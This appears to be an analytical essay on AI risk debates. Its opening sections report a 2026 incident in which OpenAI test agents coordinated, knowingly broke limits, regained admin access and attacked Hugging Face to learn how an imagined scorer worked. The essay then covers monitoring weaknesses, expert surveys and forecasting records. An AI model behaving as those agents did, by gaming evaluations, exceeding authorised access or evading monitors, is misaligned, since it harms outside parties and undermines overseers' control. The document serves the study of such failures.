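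They found that within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct code for any task. But the agents had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and had concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the code. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so they could have earned full marks by handing in the codes. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they imagined, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked.

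"Motive" here means the purpose an agent wrote in its reasoning, and implies nothing about feelings. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, 97 mentioned access to the scorer or information about it. This was the main motive for about 60% of the agents. For about 30%, the main motive was to get solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI system made these classifications, and the investigators had no time to check them closely.

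The agents often wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One acknowledged this and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a data set because that would be social engineering, although the same agent had done much to make the attack possible. The investigators searched the records and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them tried.

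Much of this fits the indifference argument. The investigators listed no motive involving hostility towards Hugging Face, which merely seemed to have something useful. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute, quoted by Common Dreams, said the attack "happened because the model wanted to do well on an exam".

The agents weren't single-minded, however. Some risked or gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others, often after deciding that they had little chance left. One wrote that it had a very large budget remaining, but agreed to end its run when other agents urged it to. A machine pursuing only its own score would have had no reason to do that. Present systems therefore don't resemble the paperclip machine, as the objection says, but giving too little weight to limits they had recognised was enough for the agents to carry out the attack.

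### An early loss of control or a failure of security

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, sees the attack as a reason to take loss of control seriously. He points out in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that the agents did real damage even though no person was directing them and nobody intended the attack. He adds that more powerful agents are coming soon and that nobody yet knows how to make them fully safe.

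Riemer and Peter call the same event a "gross failure of security governance". They argue that the models simply optimised for the test they had been given, and that describing an agent as "going rogue" shifts the blame from OpenAI's engineers to the technology. Crowcroft says keeping software in a sealed environment is routine. He told Live Science that he and his colleagues had built one for confidential data in Britain's National Health Service, and that the country's financial regulator has long run trading programs in sealed environments.

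Plenty of evidence supports the security reading. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking because it was testing hacking ability, and the investigators think those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. That supports Marcus's claim that ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack. OpenAI also had earlier warning. Agents had been passing each other unauthorised messages during training since May, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. The company investigated, wiped the messages and restarted its experiments on 7 July, but agents were communicating again within a day.

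Crowcroft understates what the agents did. He told Live Science that they got "no confidential stuff whatsoever", but Wijk and colleagues report that the agents reached private databases and shared what they found. He also said the logs showed only "script kiddie automation", meaning the unskilled use of ready-made attacks. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents, working together, passed milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached.

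Riemer and Peter's claim that the machines do "exactly what we built them to do" is also doubtful. The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and the investigators saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. A weaker version of the claim may be true, because OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate with other agents in some settings, and they may have treated messages from their peers as instructions.

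Bad security let the agents reach Hugging Face, but it doesn't explain why they tried. The escape alone is weak evidence about their goals, but their written reasoning is stronger, because agents that had misunderstood the rules would not have kept writing that they were breaking them.

This evidence has serious limits. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could cover, and it could remove non-public information from their published findings. The agreed questions left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI describes as an internal prototype not intended for release, and the investigators couldn't run experiments on it.

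The three people also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. When the forum LessWrong reposted their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter objected that this method would fail if the models really were scheming together.

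### What would separate the two readings

The readings lead to different expectations about what happens once developers take security seriously.

| What to watch | If the main problem is security | If the main problem is the agents' goals |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in well-secured environments | Escapes stop and attempts become rare | Attempts continue, and some succeed |
| More capable models | They respect limits at least as well | They break limits more often or in more ambitious ways |
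| Training against the behaviour | It works, even in unfamiliar situations | It works only in familiar situations, or models learn to hide the behaviour |

Evidence from well-secured tests has to include escape attempts as well as escapes, since a strong enough barrier would stop an agent whatever its goals were. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company strengthened its isolation, monitoring and alignment training during a two-week pause after the attack. It restarted a large training run under the new requirements on 28 August. How often agents in that run tried to escape would be good evidence for one reading or the other.

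The July records show that the behaviour continued after a partial repair. Before restarting its experiments, OpenAI had worked to close a flaw that gave agents administrator access to one of its internal systems, but agents had gained that access again by 13 July. Crowcroft could reply that the environment still wasn't properly secured, and he might be right. But the same reply could be made after any escape, so the security explanation is testable only if its defenders say in advance what proper security would be.

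A simulation avoids this difficulty because testers can see what the agent would do without letting it reach anything real. They could then count how often each model tries to go out of bounds, separately from how often it succeeds. This distinction matters when comparing models, because a more skilful model will succeed more often even if it tries no more often than the others.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Astra is also the more capable model, according to Fortune, so this favours the security reading. But OpenAI evaluated its own model and had also changed Astra's training, so the comparison can't show the effect of greater capability alone.

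Over a longer period, however, the cheating appears to have become more serious. In 2025 METR described models that cheated on its tests, and a year later hundreds of agents broke into another company in order to cheat. The later agents were more capable, but many also had impossible tasks and a way to work together, either of which could explain part of the difference.

The July attack can't settle the question either. Nearly all the attackers were prototype agents, but without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, nobody can tell whether the prototype was more likely than Sol to join in.

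OpenAI credits Astra's better results to changes at several stages of training, from the data it first learned from to the way the company graded its later work. If the improvement were real and lasting, it would be good evidence for the security reading. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that Astra is also harder to monitor through its written reasoning, where investigators found the clearest signs of misconduct in July. Its better scores could therefore mean that it misbehaves less or only that it reveals less.

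An experiment could show how much of the July behaviour came from training and how much from the test. OpenAI could rerun ExploitGym on the same prototype, first with the impossible tasks removed and then with no opening to the outside. If the cheating disappeared when every task had an honest solution, the test would be responsible for much of it. But OpenAI has deactivated the prototype and barred even its own researchers from accessing it. METR wants companies to investigate how training produces such motives, and says it has documented dozens of incidents across all the major developers, so researchers could study models other than the July prototype.

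## How expert opinion divides and how much it counts as evidence

People who have studied the same records of the Hugging Face attack disagree about what it means, and few readers can check the records. Readers might instead ask what most experts think. Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, and they differ for each of the four claims (possibility, date, pace and danger).

### One survey and two dates

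The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers similar questions since 2016. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, the group emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

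AI Impacts asked them when there would be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence". Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, an earlier round, defines this as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The combined answer was 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey.

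AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the answer was 2098. The two dates can't both be right. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. AI Impacts isn't sure why the gap is so large, though it thinks the wording contributes. Perhaps people think of benchmarks when asked about tasks, but of jobs such as nursing when asked about occupations. The change of wording moved the answer by 56 years, nearly three times as far as eight years of AI progress did.

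Other surveys used different thresholds. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported an early poll that asked about machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person. They ran it partly because some people ignored the subject or considered it science fiction. AI Impacts deliberately chose a more demanding definition, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported a 2019 survey that set the threshold at almost all economically relevant tasks.

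| Survey | Answers collected | What AI must be able to do | Date for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040–2050 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | Almost all economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |

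The first and third rows give similar dates, but the third is for a much harder test, so opinion has probably shifted further towards an early arrival than the dates alone suggest.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Its June 2026 update defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it had. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), rather than the 50% a reader might infer from the date alone.

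The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of these, 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. Only 4% thought it impossible. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Someone could say without contradiction that AGI exists by this definition but is 24 years away by the Forecasting Research Institute's.

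### Whether today's methods are enough

Many researchers expect AGI eventually but doubt that present methods will produce it. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a panel report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. In the survey, 76% of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

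This figure concerns only scaling up, which means using more data and more chips, though sceptics often cite it as a rejection of the idea that AGI is near. Reasoning models came from a change in training as well as from scale, and a respondent could have expected several more such changes within a few years. In the Cybernews poll, 52% of researchers said AGI would need a fundamental discovery, yet about two-thirds of all the researchers thought AGI existed already or would within five years. At least some of those who said a discovery was needed must therefore expect it soon or think it has already happened.

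The best-known sceptic about present methods is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. LeCun argues that language models won't reach human-level intelligence because they learn mostly from text. He thinks a machine also needs an internal model of the physical world so that it can plan and predict the results of its actions. He expects machines to surpass people one day, but he has called the fear that AI threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous".

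Gary Marcus agrees with LeCun about language models and has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. But he disagrees with LeCun about danger, since he thinks even today's AI is poorly controlled. Newspapers usually call both men sceptics, although a government following LeCun's advice would regulate AI much less than one following Marcus's.

### The September 2026 warning

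Experts also disagree about how fast AI would improve once it did most of the research. In its 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI Impacts asked researchers about a version of Good's argument in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, and the feedback makes technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. A little over half of respondents gave the argument at least roughly even odds of being broadly correct. Someone could accept the argument and still not expect AI to take over research until 2090, because the question was about what would follow if it did.

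On 28 September 2026, 22 authors published a much more urgent statement, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, through a University of Cambridge programme. They included Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek. All wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). LeCun took no part, according to HotNews' *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

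Leading AI researchers who warn of an intelligence explosion point out that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI. They argue that once AI reaches expert level at this work, a single company could use the chips it already owns to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, which could set off Good's feedback loop. Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) reports their estimate, based on some existing models, that progress could become ten times as fast within a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

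They don't claim that this is certain or has begun. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports their view that the newest systems are probably approaching the turning point. The possible brakes they list are shortages of data and computing power, diminishing returns, work that is hard to automate, and the three months or more it takes to train a large model. If training time didn't fall, reaching the tenfold figure would require each new model to deliver roughly two and a half years of progress at today's pace, unless much of the improvement came from changes that need no new training run.

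Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere* reports that the authors describe their evidence as preliminary, mixed and sometimes indirect. Some of it was already known, such as Anthropic's figures for how much of its code and research AI produces. Their statement is therefore weak as new evidence of runaway AI progress, but it is much stronger evidence that people within the field take the possibility seriously.

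It is less clear how many of their colleagues agree. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those at universities were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Almost everyone favoured making companies disclose more, but they were split on whether governments should set "red lines".

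Forecasts of the pace also vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that in May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. In a pilot study that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters gave forecasts of between 8% and 20% that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Clark's estimate is much higher, but part of the difference may be that the questions differ. An AI could build its successor alone without building it three times as fast, especially if the company were short of chips.

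### What a 10% risk refers to

The most quoted number in the debate is a 10% chance that AI ends in catastrophe. That was the median answer in AI Impacts' latest survey, up from 5% a year earlier, and the average was 18%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) quotes the question as covering "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes outcomes where people survive but lose all say in their future. Answers to the previous survey ranged from 0% to 100%, so the median does not show how widely respondents disagreed.

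In September 2026 several researchers gave their own estimates of the risk from AI after Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hinton told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate, and International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as adding, "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*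 (2026) collects some higher estimates and notes that they rest on different assumptions.

| Who | Outcome | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median AI Impacts respondent | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
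| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | None stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Hubinger's estimate and the median respondent's are both usually quoted as "10%", but Hubinger's is far more alarming because it covers only ten years and counts only extinction. Williams's 70% can't be converted into an overall risk without knowing how likely he thinks regulation or a slowdown is. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives no percentage. He argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die, whenever it is built.

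"Catastrophe" can also mean much less than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. Either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion would count as a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so an expert could expect several such catastrophes without expecting any threat to human survival.

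Researchers who accept a serious risk of extinction don't necessarily worry about it most. In AI Impacts' survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. This is compatible with the 10% figure, because people's main concern isn't always the risk they consider most serious.

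Experts also disagree about how to respond to the risk. About a third of AI Impacts' respondents wanted AI to develop more slowly over the next five years, but another third wanted it to develop faster. In the Cybernews poll almost two years later, more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Opinion may well have shifted after the attack on Hugging Face, but Cybernews asked a different question of a much smaller group, so the two polls can't show by how much.

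### Why forecasters failed to persuade each other

The two sides might disagree simply because neither has heard the other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2023 and published the results in 2024 as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk". It recruited 11 specialists who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks, they read and debated each other's arguments. They also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

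Hardly anyone's forecast changed much. The concerned group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The question expected to bring the groups closest together was whether testers would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown, but participants expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

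The gap is hard to close because the two groups start so far apart. A probability of 20% implies odds about 200 times as high as a probability of 0.12% does. If a sceptic saw evidence four times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, their estimate would rise from 0.12% to about 0.5%. The sceptic would need about four independent pieces of such evidence to reach the concerned group's 20%.

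The groups agreed about more than their headline numbers suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economically important cognitive work by 2100. When the institute extended the period to a thousand years and included severe harm short of extinction, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. They disagreed mainly about how quickly powerful AI could overwhelm human institutions, and how much evidence anyone should demand before predicting something unprecedented. Sceptics thought that people would have time to notice problems and respond.

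The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. It also predates most of the evidence from 2026. But it does make it unlikely that people who have spent weeks on the subject disagree because they don't know the other side's arguments.

Ignorance may matter more among AI researchers in general. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for the argument behind Bostrom's paperclip example. The experts fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

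Field's data can't establish that the sceptics would worry if they read more, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Still, it would be a mistake to treat a researcher's lack of concern as a considered rejection of an argument they have never encountered.

Experts who know the same facts can also read them differently. *When AI Builds AI* (2026) summarises a July 2025 workshop held by its publisher, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Some observers see researchers' use of AI tools as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see something closer to what CSET describes as the switch from paper to spreadsheets. The Cybernews poll defined recursive self-improvement as AI helping to make a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention.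 About 26% of the researchers said this exists already, while 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years, so they disagreed partly about what AI can do now.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, some going back to the 1950s. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which is soon enough to be exciting but late enough that the forecaster may have retired before anyone checks. They also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. Critics of AI forecasting still repeat this finding, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced it to a spreadsheet error and said that Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

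Armstrong and Sotala's pattern is a reason to distrust any single forecast of "about 20 years", including AI Impacts' latest date, which was 18 years away when researchers gave it. But the pattern is a poor explanation for why that date has moved 19 years earlier since 2016, because a forecast that is always about 20 years away moves one year later each year.

Forecasters have also revised their estimates in the wrong direction. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that when researchers from the 2016 survey answered again in 2019, their date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, which convinced many people that large language models could be useful for almost any written task.

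Since then, panels have repeatedly underestimated AI on tests with clear answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and AI specialists 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. More recently, the median expert on the institute's panel expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. An error of about five years is large, although the problems change over time and a later set might be harder.

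These misses make it more likely that the same panels' dates for AGI are too late, but they are weaker evidence about danger. When the institute checked its 2022 forecasts, the participants who had been most accurate so far were not clearly more or less worried about an AI catastrophe than the rest.

Forecasters who expect fast progress have made the opposite mistake of overestimating it. The best test is "AI 2027", a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027 and superintelligent by about the end of that year. In February 2026 the team graded its predictions for 2025. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

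If that ratio held throughout, the superhuman programmer would arrive around March 2028 and superintelligence in the first half of 2029. A sceptic can fairly say that the scenario was too fast, and a believer that it was off by little more than a year. The grade is weak evidence for either view, because the authors marked their own work and because the predictions for 2025 were the easier ones to get right. They tested an ordinary forecast of fast progress, since AI in the scenario was not yet doing most of its own research that year. The predicted intelligence explosion comes later.

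The AI Futures Project also invites the public to make forecasts. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The forecasters' median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030. Their accuracy on benchmarks is only slight evidence for that date, because predicting next year's test scores is very different from predicting when AI will beat people at everything.

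### Who answers and what they stand to gain

The choice of experts can determine a survey's result. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that of the 170 people in Müller and Bostrom's poll, 72 had attended a conference on AGI and only 29 came from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. People who make a career of AGI tend to think it can be built. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni instead asked fellows of the AAAI, who are mostly senior scientists, when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never. Etzioni took this to show that experts didn't consider superintelligence a threat, but he had asked them only when it would arrive.

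AI Impacts avoids that kind of selection by surveying published authors, and in its 2023 survey most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. But AI Impacts thinks its latest survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading companies, which now publish less. These staff see unreleased models, but they also chose to work on advanced AI and are paid to do it, so including more of them would add both better information and more bias.

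Interviews with insiders have the same problem. In 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published video interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom discussed human extinction. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts, that safety teams were overrepresented, and that most who agreed to take part had something they wanted to say. Palisade admits that the sample isn't representative. The interviews can show that such fears exist inside the companies, but not how common they are.

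Survey wording can mislead even when the sample is good. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030, and asked its panel what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each as the best match. It then presented the answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. A critic objects in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) that the share of panellists who choose a scenario is different from the probability that it happens. Suppose everybody is certain that progress will fall between moderate and rapid, and expects the panel to split evenly over which description fits better. Those two scenarios would get 50% each, even though nobody doubted what would happen. The critic also says that even the slowest scenario was very ambitious, which left people who expected little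 progress without a suitable choice.

The effect can be enormous for rare events. In 2023 the same institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others, who first saw examples of unlikely events and answered in the form "1 in so many", gave a median of 1 in 15 million. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, so their answers may be steadier. But a researcher who answers 10% for extinction could partly be using the number to mean "unlikely, but I take it seriously".

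Agreement between experts is also weaker evidence if they learned their numbers from each other. In an extreme case, a study put AI Impacts' extinction question to 241 language models, which answered 10%. Those models learned from text that people wrote, including a great deal about AI risk, so their answer adds almost no evidence beyond the human one. Researchers read the same surveys and posts, so when several well-known people say "10%" in the same month, they may not have made separate estimates.

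Commercial interest could lead experts to exaggerate the threat or play it down. A company that warns of superhuman AI also advertises how powerful its products are, while a company that sells chips or ordinary software benefits if governments worry less about AI. LeCun has founded a company to develop an alternative to language models, so he gains if investors think language models are a dead end. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that people should be suspicious of what she says because the laboratory pays her.

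This kind of suspicion is more useful for judging whether people are sincere than whether they are right. Coxon insisted that the fear inside the companies "is not a marketing stunt", and his resignation makes that easier to believe, since someone running a stunt would normally keep the job. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, also said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Both may be sincere, but Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky were also sincere when they wrongly expected machines to match people within a generation.

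## How the "science fiction" label affected research on AI risk

Surveys record what researchers think about a question, but not whether they could have worked on it without harming their careers. For decades, many AI researchers regarded the singularity as a subject for futurists and novelists. That attitude may have held back research on AI risk, or it may have protected AI research from a bad idea. Sociologists had already used much older disputes to study how scientists exclude a subject in this way.

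### Boundary work

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) used *boundary work* to mean scientists' public descriptions of science that are meant to set it apart from a rival activity. Scientists tend to do this when they want to take over another profession's territory, keep money and authority from rivals who also claim to be scientists, or avoid outside control.

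One of his cases is phrenology, whose followers claimed to read character from the bumps on a person's skull. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists argued that phrenologists had religious ambitions, that their theories were too vague to test, and that they appealed to the public instead of experts. When a critic's measurements contradicted a claim about the size of one part of the brain, the leading phrenologist, George Combe, replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. He compared himself to Galileo. Edinburgh University denied him a chair, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science wouldn't let him form a phrenology section.

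The anatomists had reputations and posts to protect, but they were also right that phrenology didn't work. Gieryn warns against treating boundary work as bad faith, since scientists can sincerely believe a description of science that also benefits them. Psychologists later adopted some ideas from phrenology's founder, Franz Joseph Gall, without accepting Combe as a colleague.

In a later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from everything else. So calling the singularity unscientific is a weak objection unless the critic gives a reason, such as a lack of evidence.

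### The 2009 panel

In 2008 the president of the AAAI set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. They met the next year at Asilomar in California, a site chosen partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering.

In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. The group that discussed these ideas suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely, and explaining "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm".

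This was a fairly pure case of boundary work. Horvitz and Selman contrast the panel of experts with the general public, futurists and science fiction authors. They mention Kurzweil, popular films and Isaac Asimov's robot stories, but not I. J. Good. They also don't explain why an intelligence explosion is unlikely. They come closest when they remark that AI scientists themselves found the field's progress somewhat disappointing.

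The panel's members still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, a description that fits much of today's AI safety research. Some also wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" better and to study how likely one was.

Both chairs later changed their position. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides from a later talk, Selman recalls that the warnings had come from outside AI and seemed alarmist. He says that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines had finally begun to see and hear. Horvitz went further and helped write the September 2026 warning about an intelligence explosion.

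It is reasonable to change one's mind as the technology improves, and doing so doesn't prove that the panel misjudged the evidence available in 2009. The panel's advice to reassure the public seems harder to defend, because it used slow progress in the recent past to reassure people about the distant future.

### Dropping the word "Singularity"

Yudkowsky's organisation was originally called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In June 2012 the institute asked for other names in an online post, *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*. An AI researcher had seen the word "Singularity" and replied with a critique of Kurzweil, although the institute worked on a different theory. One reader agreed that a new name would prevent this confusion.

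The science writer John Horgan had made the same mistake. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he admits that a 2008 interview went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

The institute hadn't expected to change its name within a year, but in December 2012 it sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a separate organisation associated with Kurzweil. The institute, by then renamed MIRI, said it had agreed to change its name as part of the sale, to avoid confusion between the two brands (MIRI, 2013). The sale explains the timing, but the earlier post shows that the word "singularity" was already putting off people the institute wanted to reach.

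MIRI added that researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". This is weaker evidence of stigma than it might seem, because MIRI was explaining why it had picked such a general name and didn't say that the researchers objected to "Singularity" in particular.

*The Singularity Wars*, a supporter's history of these organisations, says that the new name, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dropped "two taboo words at once", "singularity" and "artificial intelligence". The writer says the second had been taboo in the software industry since funding for AI collapsed in the early 1990s, and recalls working for a software company where nobody used the phrase even internally, although one of the founders had a master's degree in AI. If this experience was typical, AI researchers' own field had recently been disreputable,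 which gave them good reason to keep their distance from anything that sounded like hype.

### Who counts as an expert

In 2016 Eden complained that critics of AI risk were trying to "delegitimise" the debate instead of joining it. He cited people who called the concerns cultish, and an American think tank that described Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as "fear-mongering luddites". He thought these attacks gave the largely false impression that experts disagreed about whether the subject mattered at all.

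Eden also did boundary work when he separated scientific hypotheses about the singularity from "pulp" ones. He reports that no participant in his conference sessions argued for ignoring the risks of AI. That proves little, because researchers who think a subject worthless rarely attend conferences about it.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, made the best-known dismissal of AI risk in 2015. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. His objection was that the danger was too remote to work on, not that it was unscientific. That is a reasonable argument about priorities if people would have time to respond later. A Martian colony would fill up slowly and visibly, but an intelligence explosion might take months. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, a computer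 scientist at Berkeley, instead likened AI research to a plan to move the whole human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there.

Oren Etzioni's 2016 article in MIT Technology Review is a clearer case of boundary work, because his argument depended on who counted as an expert. Etzioni and Ng had both served on the 2009 panel, according to AAAI's list of members. Etzioni used his poll of AAAI fellows to argue that the real experts, unlike Bostrom, saw no threat to humanity, and he quoted one fellow who called Bostrom a professional scaremonger. Edinburgh's critics of phrenology had argued similarly. They challenged Combe to name one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology, and they questioned Combe's motives.

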